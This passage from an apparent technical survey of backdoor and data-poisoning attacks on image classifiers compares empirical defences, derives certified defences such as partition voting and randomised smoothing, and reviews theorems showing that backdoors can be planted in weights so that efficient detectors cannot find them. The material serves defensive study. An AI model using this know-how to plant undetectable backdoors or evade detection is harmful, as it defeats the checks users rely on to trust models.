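Abad and colleagues tested how well published defences work outside the conditions their developers chose. They ran more than 3,000 experiments, of which 2,798 finished successfully, and the main comparison covered 15 defences. They varied the attack, the dataset (MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet), the architecture (three convolutional networks and a vision transformer) and the poisoning rate (0%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%).

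The table gives average clean accuracy and ASR, in per cent, at a poisoning rate of 5%.

| Defence | CIFAR-100, clean accuracy | CIFAR-100, ASR | ImageNet, clean accuracy | ImageNet, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural attention distillation | 61.8 | 20.5 | 0.1 | 50.0 |
| Metasift | 12.2 | 47.5 | 71.1 | 0.5 |
| Trap and Replace | 53.3 | 17.9 | 14.4 | 11.0 |
| Spectral signatures | 55.0 | 79.6 | 15.5 | 97.7 |

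Metasift was the best of the four defences on ImageNet but left the classifier nearly useless on CIFAR-100. Neural attention distillation was the best on CIFAR-100, but it reduced the classifier's clean accuracy on ImageNet to that of random guessing among 1,000 classes.

The poisoning rate also changed how the defences ranked. On CIFAR-100, Metasift's average attack success rate (ASR) rose from 8.3% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% to 68.3% at 20%, while neural attention distillation's fell from 32.0% to 25.0%. Results also depended on the architecture. Trap and Replace reduced the ASR to about 7% on one convolutional network but only to about 51% on the vision transformer.

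Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, and acknowledge that this probably understates how well several defences could perform. Some runs failed or timed out, so the averages do not all cover the same experiments. When they repeated one CIFAR-100 setting ten times at a 0.5% poisoning rate, the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of the defences.

Some defences reduced accuracy even when there was no attack. On unpoisoned CIFAR-100 data, Metasift's average clean accuracy was 12.6%, compared with about 80% for the same four architectures without a defence. Most of the papers in the review don't discuss this case. Pichler and colleagues similarly complain that developers of detection methods rarely report how often their methods flag clean models.

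Abad and colleagues also recorded each paper's threat model: what the defender knows about the model and trigger, which data and extra models are available, and what the defender may change. If a paper omits these details, its ASR can't be compared fairly with another's. A trusted clean sample lets a defender measure a normal baseline, which isn't possible with only the suspect training set. Knowing the approximate amount of poison also helps. Khaddaj and colleagues deleted 10% of the training set in seven experiments but 20% in the eighth, because that training set contained more poison. A defender who didn't know this would have had no reason to delete more.

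The attacker's knowledge matters just as much. Only about 58% of the reviewed papers consider an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and designs the attack around it. If one defence has an ASR of 5% against a fixed attack and another has 15% against an adaptive attack, the figures don't show which is safer. Abad and colleagues' own experiments used five existing attacks and kept each defence's original assumptions about the defender's resources, so their averages do not rank the defences under a common threat model.

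## Proving that a limited number of poisoned examples cannot change a prediction

The defences in the previous section depend on an assumption about the trigger, the poison or the clean data. A certificate replaces it with a limit on how much of the training set the attacker changed. Write $f_S$ for the classifier that a learner produces from a training set $S$, and let $d(S,S')$ measure how much two training sets differ. A pointwise certificate of size $k$ at an input $x$ is a proof that

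$$f_{S'}(x)=f_S(x)\quad\text{for every } S' \text{ with } d(S,S')\le k.$$

The defender computes the certificate from the training set as received, which may already contain poisoned examples. If the attacker made at most $k$ changes, the clean set is one of the sets $S'$, so training on it would have given the same prediction at $x$.

A certified prediction can still be wrong. For example, a learner that ignores its data and always returns $+1$ has an unlimited certificate at every input. Experimenters therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate of at least a given size.

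### What counts as one change

*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) uses the Hamming distance, which is the number of positions at which two training sets of equal size differ, so it covers only replacements. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses the symmetric difference, which is the number of examples that belong to exactly one of the two sets. The symmetric difference counts an insertion or a deletion as one change and a replacement as two, because a replacement removes one example and inserts another.

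| Attack | Hamming distance | Symmetric difference |
|---|---|---|
| add 500 examples | not defined | 500 |
| delete 500 examples | not defined | 500 |
| replace 500 examples | 500 | 1,000 |
| change 500 labels | 500 | 1,000 |

A certificate of 500 in symmetric difference thus covers 500 added examples but only 250 overwritten ones.

### Partition, train and vote

Deep Partition Aggregation obtains certificates for any deterministic learner, including a neural network, in three steps:

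1. Apply a fixed hash function that turns each labelled example into a whole number, and use that number to assign the example to one of $N$ disjoint parts. For images, Levine and Feizi used the sum of the pixel values.
2. Train one classifier on each part.
3. At test time, return the label with the most votes, breaking ties by a fixed order of the labels.

An example's hash depends only on that example, so adding or deleting one example changes one part and leaves the other $N-1$ classifiers unchanged. This also requires training to give the same result every time, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each part and fix the random seed. The attacker may know the hash function and choose which parts to poison.

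Suppose there are 50 parts and the votes at some input are 32, 14 and 4. In the worst case, every part the attacker touches switches its vote from the leader to the runner-up, which reduces the lead of 18 by two. Eight changes leave the leader ahead by 24 to 22, nine produce a tie at 23, and ten reverse the result. The prediction survives any nine insertions or deletions if ties favour the leader, and any eight if they do not. In general, with $n_c$ votes for the leading label $c$, the certificate is

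$$\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\ne c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbf 1[c'<c]\big)}{2}\right\rfloor,$$

where the indicator gives an extra vote to any rival that would win a tie.

A replacement can remove an example from one part and add its substitute to another. Five replacements can therefore change ten parts, and the certificate in this example covers only four replacements, however ties are broken. Hanneke and colleagues use a similar learner but divide the training set by position in the list. A replacement then changes only one part, but an insertion near the start could move examples across every later boundary. The rule for dividing the training set therefore has to suit the kind of change that the theorem's budget counts.

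The calculation is cautious because it assumes that an attacker who changes any of the data in a part controls that part's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) instead pursues exact certificates for attacks on labels. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) also pursues exact certificates, using an optimisation method in which some variables must be whole numbers.

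### What the vote establishes about a backdoor

For a backdoor attack, the certificate has to hold at the input with the trigger, $\tau(x)$, as *Pre-trained Encoders in Self-Supervised Learning Improve Secure and Privacy-preserving Supervised Learning* (2022) specifies. A certificate at $x$ does not imply one at $\tau(x)$, because the votes there may be quite different.

In the version of the plane example in which $x_1$ varies, the defender divides the data into 50 parts that each contain both classes, and trains a classifier on each part by choosing the boundary furthest from the training points. Without poison, every classifier ignores $x_2$, so all 50 label a triggered negative input $-1$. One poisoned example can plant the backdoor in only one part's classifier, so ten poisoned examples change at most ten votes. In the worst case, the vote is 40 to 10 for $-1$, and the certificate is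 14 or 15, depending on how ties are broken. This exceeds the attacker's ten insertions, so the defender can prove that they did not change the prediction.

With 20 poisoned examples in different parts, the vote is 30 to 20 and the answer is still right. But the poison has reduced the lead from which the defender calculates the certificate, so the certificate is now 4 or 5, too small to cover 20 insertions. The vote withstands 24 insertions, but a defender who sees only the poisoned set can certify at most 12. Experiments usually avoid this loss by starting from a clean training set and asking how many changes an attacker would need.

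The certificate can also apply to a wrong prediction. Suppose the learner instead broke ties in favour of $w=(1,3)$, which labels all ordinary inputs correctly. All 50 classifiers would then label triggered negatives $+1$ without any poison, and the certificate would be as large as 50 votes allow. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states that voting protects against backdoors, assuming that the trigger fails without poisoning.

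We can test this assumption using the clean model's rate on triggered inputs, the baseline from the section on measuring success. Suppose that, after training on clean data, the vote assigns a label other than $t$, with a certificate of at least $k$, to a fraction $a$ of triggered non-target inputs. Then any attack that uses this trigger and makes at most $k$ changes has an ASR of at most $1-a$.

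### How many changes the vote can tolerate

Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a 43-class dataset of German traffic signs. The median certificate in the table is the number of insertions or deletions at which certified accuracy is 50%. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Data | Parts | One classifier's accuracy | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 76.97 | 95.85 | 448 |
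| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.54 | 93.36 | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.39 | 70.16 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.17 | 55.65 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.20 | 44.52 | none |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.94 | 89.20 | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.64 | 55.90 | 4 |

No certificate can exceed half the number of parts, so large certificates need many parts, which leaves less data for each classifier. With 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10, each classifier trains on about 50 images, and the vote is right less than half the time even without an attack.

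Nine changes on CIFAR-10 amount to four altered images out of 50,000, while the clean-label attack of Yu and colleagues altered 500. Levine and Feizi certified predictions on ordinary test images without triggers, so these figures do not measure protection against any particular trigger.

Certificates are much larger if the attacker can change only labels. Levine and Feizi's variant for this case assigns images to parts without using their labels, so a changed label affects only one part. Every classifier can also learn features from all the images, since the attacker has not altered them. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, the variant achieved 89.02% accuracy and a median certificate of 392 label changes, fewer than the 1,500 used by the FLIP attack described earlier.

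*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) enlarges the certificates by using each example to train several classifiers, chosen according to a fixed pattern. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if accurate prediction needs $n_0$ clean examples, a training set of size $n$ can tolerate only on the order of $n/n_0$ poisoned ones. If this is true, both voting methods are within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided they use the most data-efficient learner.

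### The best possible error under targeted poisoning

Hanneke and colleagues prove a limit of this kind for two-label problems. The attacker sees the training set and the test example, then replaces up to a fraction $\rho$ of the training set to cause an error on that one example. In the realisable setting, the smallest error that a learner can guarantee is

$$\Theta(\text{VC}(H)\cdot\rho),$$

which means that the upper and lower bounds match up to a constant factor. The result holds for any sample size of at least $1/\rho$. Unlike the clean error in the first section, this error does not go to zero as the training set grows.

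Their learner splits the data into about $7\rho n$ parts of at least $1/(7\rho)$ examples each and takes a majority vote. The attacker can alter at most $\rho n$ parts, one seventh of them, so a wrong majority requires at least $1/2-1/7=5/14$ of the classifiers to be wrong before the attack. A good learner with $1/(7\rho)$ clean examples has an expected error of order $7\rho\,\text{VC}(H)$, so by Markov's inequality the probability of a wrong majority is at most $14/5$ times this error. Using an arbitrary ERM as the base learner can add a logarithmic factor, as in the standard guarantee.

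To see why the lower bound holds, suppose $H$ can label $\text{VC}(H)$ points in every possible way, and all but one of these points have probability $\rho/2$ each. If the test input is one of these rare points, the attacker can usually replace every training example at that point. The training set then contains no information about the point's label, so the learner is wrong half the time for a random labelling. The rare points have a total probability of about $\text{VC}(H)\rho/2$, so the error is about $\text{VC}(H)\rho/4$.

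With constants set to one, replacing a fraction $\rho = 0.1\%$ of the data gives an error bound of 0.3% for lines in the plane and about 10% for linear classifiers in 100 dimensions. For a neural network whose VC dimension exceeds $1/\rho$, the bound is above 100% and therefore useless.

When no classifier in $H$ is perfect, Hanneke and colleagues show that an attacker can force every deterministic learner to make at least about twice the error of the best classifier in $H$. Randomised learners can avoid this doubling. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) prove that the optimal excess error over the best classifier is of order $\sqrt{\text{VC}(H)\,\rho}$, up to logarithmic factors. For lines in the plane and $\rho=0.1\%$, this square root is about 5.5 percentage points. Their learner draws a classifier at random, favouring those with low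 training error, and a version of it keeps the same guarantee even if the attacker sees the random bits in advance.

These theorems allow an attacker to tailor the poison to each test input. Such an attacker is stronger than a backdoor attacker, who must use one poisoned training set for all test inputs. But the error is an average over $D$, so, as with the standard guarantee, a low error does not imply that the vote has a large certificate at $\tau(x)$ or that its prediction there is correct.

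### Adding noise to the training data and the input

A stronger certificate compares the triggered input after poisoned training with the ordinary input after clean training:

$$f_{S'}(x')=f_S(x)\quad\text{whenever } d(S,S')\le k \text{ and } \|x'-x\|\le s.$$

If the clean model classifies $x$ correctly, the poisoned model then classifies $x'$ correctly too, and we don't need to assume separately that the trigger fails on a clean model. This certificate therefore has to rule out adversarial perturbations of length up to $s$ as well as backdoors.

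Randomised smoothing can provide such a guarantee. It adds random noise to the data many times and returns the most common prediction. If the noise is large compared with the attacker's changes, those changes can only slightly alter how often each label is predicted. In *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020) treat training and prediction as a single function of the training images, their labels and the test image, and add noise to all three. They trained 10,000 small networks on noisy versions of 100 black-and-white images of the digits 1 and 7. The method certified correct labels for 36% of test images against a total of two changed pixels or labels. This does not cover even one mislabelled poisoned example with a one-pixel trigger, which needs three changes: a training pixel, a training label and a test pixel.

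Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2022), in *BagFlip*, also certify predictions against attackers who modify both the training set and the test input. Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, prove a general theorem that allows such joint changes, but the certificate they use in their experiments holds the triggered input fixed. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every training input, train many models and take a vote. Let $p_1$ be a lower bound on the leading label's probability and $p_2$ an upper bound on the runner-up's. If the attacker added a trigger of length $s$ to $m$ training inputs, the patterns did not change the prediction provided that

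$$s<\frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt m}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right).$$

With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_1=0.999$ and $p_2=0.001$, the right-hand side is about $1.55/\sqrt m$. Changing one pixel from black to white is a perturbation of length 1, so the certificate covers at most two images changed in this way.

It also does not cover changed labels. In the running example, it would compare training on $(-1,1)$ labelled $+1$ with training on $(-1,0)$ labelled $+1$. The second dataset lacks the trigger but still has the wrong label, so a certified prediction may differ from that of a classifier trained on clean data.

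Weber and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on 0.1% of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 training data, with triggers of length 0.1. They trained 1,000 models for each dataset and measured certified accuracy only on triggered images that fooled an ordinary model. For a one-pixel trigger, certified accuracy was 23.5% on MNIST and 24.5% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 92.7% to 92.6% on MNIST and from 59.9% to 56.7% on CIFAR-10.

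### Combining the two budgets with privacy profiles

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) proves joint certificates for a wider range of training methods. Its threat model has separate budgets for the training set and the test input, as in the stronger certificate above. The method comes from differential privacy, a theory of randomised procedures whose output distribution changes little when someone alters a few data records.

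Let $M$ be a randomised procedure that trains a model and classifies an input, let $X$ be the original training set and input together, and let $X'$ be any permitted alteration. The privacy profile gives, for each number $\epsilon$, the smallest $\delta(\epsilon)$ such that

$$\Pr[M(X)\in B]\le e^{\epsilon}\Pr[M(X')\in B]+\delta(\epsilon)$$

for every event $B$ and every permitted $X'$. Taking $B$ to be the event that $M$ returns the leading label and rearranging, that label still has probability at least $e^{-\epsilon}(p_1-\delta(\epsilon))$ after the attack. The same step bounds from below the probability that $M$ does not return the runner-up. The prediction is therefore safe if

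$$\max_\epsilon e^{-\epsilon}\big(p_1-\delta(\epsilon)\big)+\max_\epsilon e^{-\epsilon}\big(1-p_2-\delta(\epsilon)\big)>1.$$

The advantage of profiles is that training and prediction can each have their own, and standard numerical tools combine them. For Deep Partition Aggregation there is an exact formula. Think of a vote as choosing one of the $N$ classifiers at random. If the attacker has touched $k$ parts, the choice falls on a poisoned classifier with probability at most $k/N$, and its output could be anything. Otherwise only the change to the test input matters. If $\delta_b$ is the profile of the noise added to that input, the combined profile is

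$$\delta(\epsilon)=\frac kN+\left(1-\frac kN\right)\delta_b(\epsilon).$$

In the theorem, a replacement counts as one change. With Levine and Feizi's hash function, a replacement can change two parts, so it should count as two here as well.

For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ and a test-time trigger of length $s$, write $c=1-k/N$. The condition becomes

$$c\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\!\Big(1-\frac{1-p_1}{c}\Big)-\frac s\sigma\right)+c\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\!\Big(1-\frac{p_2}{c}\Big)-\frac s\sigma\right)>1.$$

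When $s=0$, the condition reduces to $p_1-p_2>2k/N$. For the votes of 32, 14 and 4, this certifies the prediction against up to eight changes, which matches the earlier result when ties go against the leader.

Now suppose the same vote shares, 64% and 28%, are averages over noisy copies of the input. The longest trigger that the condition covers is about $0.47\sigma$ if the attacker changes no training examples, $0.28\sigma$ with four insertions and $0.06\sigma$ with eight, because the insertions and the trigger both reduce the same lead. A larger lead raises the limit, which is about $1.47\sigma$ with 100 parts, shares of 95% and 5%, and nine insertions. At $\sigma=0.2$ that is a length of 0.29, still much smaller than the change when one pixel goes from black to white. More noise would allow a longer trigger if the vote shares stayed the same, but it also makes images harder to classify,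 which tends to reduce the lead.

The framework also covers DP-SGD, which is gradient descent that limits each example's influence on a step and then adds noise. If the attacker can add or remove $k$ examples, the certificate must hold for each of the $k+1$ ways of splitting them between additions and removals. Checking each case separately gives a larger certificate than using one profile for all of them. The paper corrects an earlier DP-SGD certificate that did not account for the attacker's growing influence on each step as $k$ increases.

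The experiments compared voting with DP-SGD for several test-time trigger lengths, using 100 parts on CIFAR-10 and 100 or 130 on MNIST. With 100 parts, each CIFAR-10 classifier is trained on about 500 images, and voting can certify a prediction against at most 50 insertions. The paper acknowledges that the guarantees can reduce accuracy and that certifying DP-SGD requires training many models.

Every model started from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, to limit the loss of accuracy. The budget $k$ counts only changes to the MNIST or CIFAR-10 training set, so the certificate does not cover a backdoor already in the pretrained network.

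## Deciding whether a trained model contains a backdoor

Someone who downloads a pretrained network usually receives only its weights. The supplier may have changed the training data, the random numbers used in training or the weights themselves, so the user can't assume that anyone ran ERM honestly. Inspecting a single model doesn't show whether its training was honest, because in the plane example honest ERM can return the backdoored classifier $f_B$ by chance. A definition of "backdoored" therefore has to compare the supplier's models with the distribution of models that honest training produces.

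In a larger version of the running example, the linear classifier has 1,000 extra coordinates that are zero in all clean data. Honest training draws their starting weights from a standard normal distribution and ends with $w_1=1$. Gradient descent without a penalty leaves the extra weights unchanged, as it did with $w_2$ in the plane example. A trigger that adds 2 to one extra coordinate flips the negative input to $+1$ if that coordinate's weight exceeds 0.5, which has probability 31%. A malicious supplier secretly picks one extra coordinate and redraws its weight until it exceeds 0.5.

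A clean model has 308.5 such weights on average, and a backdoored one has 309.2. The count typically varies by about 15 between models, so the difference is almost undetectable. If half of all models are backdoored, even the best possible test is wrong 49% of the time. The supplier gains little from this secrecy, though, because hiding the backdoor doesn't stop others from exploiting the model. Anyone who reads the weights can find about 300 other triggers that work.

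### Backdoor, Activate and the key

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, define a backdoor relative to an honest training algorithm, Train, which draws examples from $D$ and returns a classifier $h$ with labels $\pm1$. The backdoor consists of two efficient algorithms:

- **Backdoor** also draws examples from $D$. It returns a classifier $\tilde h$ and a secret key $\text{bk}$.
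- **Activate** takes an input $x$ and the key. It returns an altered input $x'$ with $\|x-x'\|\le\gamma$.

For every $x$ in a specified set, they must satisfy

$$\tilde h\big(\text{Activate}(x;\text{bk})\big)=-\tilde h(x).$$

"Efficient" means that the running time grows at most polynomially in a security parameter $N$, which the attacker can raise to make the backdoor harder to find.

Activate serves as the trigger function $\tau$, but it depends on the key and can alter each input differently. It also flips the model's output instead of producing a fixed label $t$. If Activate works on every input, the ASR equals the model's accuracy on inputs outside class $t$, because flipping a wrong output gives the correct label. An attacker who doesn't alter misclassified inputs raises the ASR to 100%. The definition places no condition on the true label of $x'$, so $\gamma$ must be small enough that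 the alteration preserves that label.

A backdoor is undetectable if, for every $D$, no efficient test $A$ can tell the two kinds of model apart. The test's advantage is

$$\left|\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\right|,$$

and it has to be negligible, meaning smaller than $1/N^c$ for every $c$ once $N$ is large enough. The strength of the guarantee depends on what the test can see:

- For **black-box** undetectability, the test can submit inputs and see the outputs.
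- For **white-box** undetectability, it receives a full description of the model, including all the weights.
- For **statistic-access** undetectability, it sees only averages over $D$, such as validation accuracy. Here the definition allows a fixed small difference instead of a negligible one.

The black-box and white-box definitions are computational because they consider only efficient tests. A statistical definition removes the time limit and requires the total variation distance between the two distributions of models to be small. If that distance is $\varepsilon$, no test has an advantage above $\varepsilon$, however much computing power it uses. In the example with 1,000 coordinates, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.019. A computational guarantee can hold even when the distributions are far apart, if no efficient test can tell them apart.

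### What the 2022 theorems prove

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, every training procedure has a black-box undetectable backdoor. One-way functions are enough to build digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored model gives the same output as the honestly trained one unless the input contains a valid signature.

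Black-box undetectability alone doesn't need this assumption. In a simpler version, the backdoor responds to a secret random pattern of $N$ bits, which any given input matches with probability $2^{-N}$. With $N=128$, a test that makes $10^{18}$ queries has a chance below $10^{-20}$ of finding any difference. Signatures add non-replicability, which means seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. A user who reads the model can detect either version by noticing the extra checking step.

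The white-box theorem covers random Fourier features, a method that passes the input through a hidden layer of random cosine functions and trains only the output layer. For any $D$ and any $\varepsilon>0$, there is a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even given all the weights and the training data. Activate changes about $d^{\varepsilon}$ of the $d$ input coordinates, so it changes about ten when $d=10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=1/4$.

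In this attack, the supplier runs the specified training algorithm on unaltered data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. The output layer can be an exact empirical risk minimiser for the given hidden layer. A user who demands proof of correct training therefore also has to check the random numbers or supply them.

The theorem assumes that at least one of two lattice problems is hard for quantum computers. A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of some basis vectors. One problem is to decide whether a lattice's shortest nonzero vector is below a given length or exceeds that length by a polynomial factor. The other is to find a full set of independent lattice vectors that are nearly as short as possible. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar theorem for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, based instead on an assumption about sparse PCA.

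These white-box theorems do not give the supplier exclusive control. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report that a user without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples in the random Fourier feature model than the key provides.

### Detection as a hypothesis test

Pichler and colleagues study a narrower problem, in which training is honest and the attacker can only poison the data. Let $B$ be the distribution of poisoned examples. The defender receives the trained parameters and some extra clean examples, and chooses between a null hypothesis and an alternative about the training set $S$:

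$$H_0: S\sim D^n,\qquad H_1: S\sim\big((1-\rho)D+\rho B\big)^n.$$

A false alarm occurs when the detector rejects $H_0$ although it is true, and a miss occurs when the detector accepts $H_0$ although it is false. A detector that always outputs "clean" has no false alarms but misses every attack, so the average of its false-alarm and miss rates is 1/2.

The hypotheses are about the training data, not the model's behaviour. Suppose the classifiers in the running example are restricted to $w_2=0$ and the attacker adds ten poisoned examples. Exact 0-1 minimisation returns the same function with or without the poisoned examples, so a test of that function has an average error of 1/2, even though the function has no backdoor. By contrast, a model with the random-feature backdoor counts as "clean" because its training data are clean.

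To find the limits of detection, Pichler and colleagues consider four defenders with increasing amounts of information:

| What the defender has | Type |
|---|---|
| the trained model and some clean examples | 0 |
| the training set and some clean examples | 1 |
| the training set and exact knowledge of $D$ | 2 |
| the training set and exact knowledge of $D$ and $B$ | 3 |

Each defender in the table can reproduce everything available to those above it, for instance by training a model on the training set. The impossibility theorem for universal tests, from the section on training-time defences, concerns type 2, so it also applies to a defender who has only the model.

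A defender who knows both distributions has a much easier task. The smallest possible average error is

$$\frac12-\frac12\,\text{TV}\Big(D^n,\big((1-\rho)D+\rho B\big)^n\Big)\ \ge\ \frac12-\frac{n\rho}{2}\,\text{TV}(D,B),$$

where TV is the total variation distance. If poisoned examples never coincide with clean ones, the test fails only when the random mixing happens to poison nothing, so the error is $(1-\rho)^n/2$. For small $\rho$, this is about 45% when the expected number of poisoned examples is 0.1, and about 0.3% when it is 5.

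The impossibility theorem depends on the defender not knowing the attack. In one illustration, the data form two Gaussian classes in the plane. The detector projects the data onto a fixed direction and checks the distribution of the projections. An attacker who knows the direction poisons the data at a rate of 50% without changing that distribution. With 150 examples, the decision boundary moves but the test's p-value is 0.24, which is no evidence of poisoning. A detector using another direction might have caught this attack.

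Pichler and colleagues show that every detector fails against some attack. Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box theorem is stronger for efficient detectors because it gives a single attack that defeats all of them, including those designed by someone who knows the attack algorithm but not the key.

Pichler and colleagues also prove that detection is possible when the number $K$ of possible examples is small. If $D$ and $B$ are at least $1-\beta$ apart in total variation, a defender who knows $D$ can achieve an average error of $\alpha$ whenever

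$$\alpha>2K\exp\left(-\frac{2n\rho^2(1-\beta)^2}{K^2}\right).$$

For $K=10$, $\rho=0.1$, $\beta=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.05$, this requires about 120,000 training examples. Restricting the permitted distributions can help too. If it is possible to learn to recognise unusual datasets within the permitted family, a defender with the training set and enough clean examples does almost as well as one who knows $D$ and $B$.

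### Statistical undetectability in deep networks

Bogdanov and colleagues prove a white-box theorem that holds for networks of any depth under three conditions. Let $d$ be the number of inputs and $r$ the width of the first layer.

- The first layer is a matrix of independent Gaussian weights that training never changes, and $r$ grows like a power of $d$ but more slowly than $d$.
- The remaining layers can stretch or shrink distances only by limited factors. Let $\Lambda$ be the ratio of the largest factor to the smallest.
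- The inputs are whole numbers in a bounded range.

The supplier can then produce a model and a key $z$, with entries $\pm1$, such that the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models is of order $\sqrt{r/d}$, up to logarithmic factors. For every input $x$, the outputs at $x$ and $x+z$ differ by at most a small $\delta_0$. If worst-case lattice problems are hard, no efficient algorithm without the key can find two different inputs whose outputs are within $\delta_1$ of each other, except with negligible probability. Up to lower-order factors,

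$$\frac{\delta_1}{\delta_0}\ \ge\ \frac{2^{d/r}}{\Lambda\sqrt{dr}}.$$

Undetectability needs no hardness assumption; one is needed only to show that other people can't match the key. With $d=10{,}000$, $r=100$, $\Lambda=1$ and all constants set to one, the distance is 0.1 and the ratio is about $10^{27}$.

An advantage of 0.1 is small but not negligible. Bogdanov and colleagues show that summing the squared weights of the first layer achieves an advantage of order $\sqrt{r/d}$. A user could combine the evidence from many independently trained models from the same supplier, and on the order of 100 models would be enough in this example.

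The key also makes two different inputs produce nearly the same output, unlike the triggers in earlier sections, for which the ASR measures how often they produce the label $t$. The theorem's conditions exclude most ordinary classifiers, because a layer that reduces many features to ten class scores also reduces the distance between some feature vectors to zero. The theorem is better suited to embedding models, which turn each input into a vector for other software to compare.

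Bogdanov and colleagues built such a model for Fashion-MNIST, with $d=784$ and $r=256$. With constants set to one and logarithmic factors ignored, the theorem gives a distance of 0.57 and a ratio of at most 0.02, so it guarantees nothing useful at this size. In separate tests on single layers with 100 inputs, the planted key produced a difference hundreds of millions of times smaller than the smallest found by three search methods. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that models with such strong keys may no longer be statistically close to honest ones, and leave open whether an efficient test could distinguish the two.

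### Hiding a backdoor in a pretrained classifier

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, consider standard image classifiers that end in fully connected layers. Their theorem compares a backdoored model with a copy of the original classifier that has random noise in some of its weights but no backdoor. The backdoored model has the same kind of noise plus a hidden signal.

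The theorem assumes that sparse PCA is hard. Sparse PCA is the problem of deciding whether $q$ Gaussian samples in $d$ dimensions have extra variance along one unknown direction with only $k$ nonzero coordinates, where $k$ is at most about $\sqrt d$. In each altered layer, $q$ is the number of altered weight columns, and the ratio of signal variance to noise variance must be $o(k\sqrt{\log d/q})$. The number of altered layers must stay constant as the layers widen. Under these conditions, the advantage of every efficient test with access to all the weights tends to zero.

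Two further assumptions are meant to ensure that the noisy copy is clean. The original classifier's top score must exceed the others by some margin on nearly all ordinary inputs, and the noise must be too small to change which score is highest on those inputs. These inputs come from $D$, so the margin assumption alone does not cover triggered inputs. The experiments partly address triggered inputs by showing that, across nine combinations of architecture and dataset, triggers succeeded about as often on the noisy copy as on the original.

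The choice of reference model is a more serious limitation. Choudhary and colleagues argue that any sound detector must accept the noisy copy because the copy makes the same predictions as a clean model. But a model repository could reject any weights that honest training would be unlikely to produce, including the noisy copy. The theorem doesn't rule out such a test.

In the experiments, the average ASR ranged from 61% to 99.6%, and three published detectors had a mean advantage of only 0.12. A simple accuracy check would have done much better in some cases. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy averaged 86.8% (standard deviation 0.6 points) for the noisy copies and 78.3% (standard deviation 4.3 points) for the backdoored models. A user who knew what accuracy to expect could have caught most of these backdoors. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns the limit of very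 wide layers. But the vision transformer lost only 0.2 points on the same dataset.

A proof that a backdoor is undetectable relative to honest training would need a mathematical description of the weights that honest training produces, and nobody has one for modern deep networks. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) proposes a backdoor for such networks but describes its undetectability as conjectural.

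| Theorem | Tests it covers | Models | Assumption for undetectability | Advantage a test may have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | efficient, queries only | any | one-way functions exist | negligible |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random Fourier features | efficient, all weights | one hidden layer of random cosine functions | lattice problems are hard for quantum computers | negligible |
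| Bogdanov and colleagues | all tests, all weights | fixed random first layer, limited stretching afterwards | none | about $\sqrt{r/d}$ |
| Choudhary and colleagues | efficient, all weights | pretrained classifiers, compared with noisy copies | sparse PCA is hard | tends to zero |

### Which algorithms would undermine the theorems

Faster algorithms matter here only if they efficiently solve the problems that the theorems assume to be hard. An efficient test for the random Fourier feature backdoor would give an efficient quantum algorithm for both lattice problems on arbitrary lattices. Algorithms that work only on lattices with extra algebraic structure therefore don't refute the assumption that these problems are hard. Subexponential algorithms for 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, don't refute it or rule out one-way functions either, because subexponential time can still be far longer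 than polynomial time.

A quantum algorithm for arbitrary lattices with a running time of about $N^{\log N}$ would be too slow to refute the assumption formally, but it would greatly weaken the guarantee at practical sizes. It would also refute subexponential hardness against quantum computers. Bogdanov and colleagues assume subexponential hardness when the first layer has only one unit. Such an algorithm would invalidate only their proof that the key is exclusive, and their backdoored models would remain statistically close to honest ones.

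The sparse PCA guarantee is weaker. Choudhary and colleagues say they can't prove that the advantage is negligible, partly because subexponential algorithms for sparse PCA already exist.

### When the trigger rule enters only through labels

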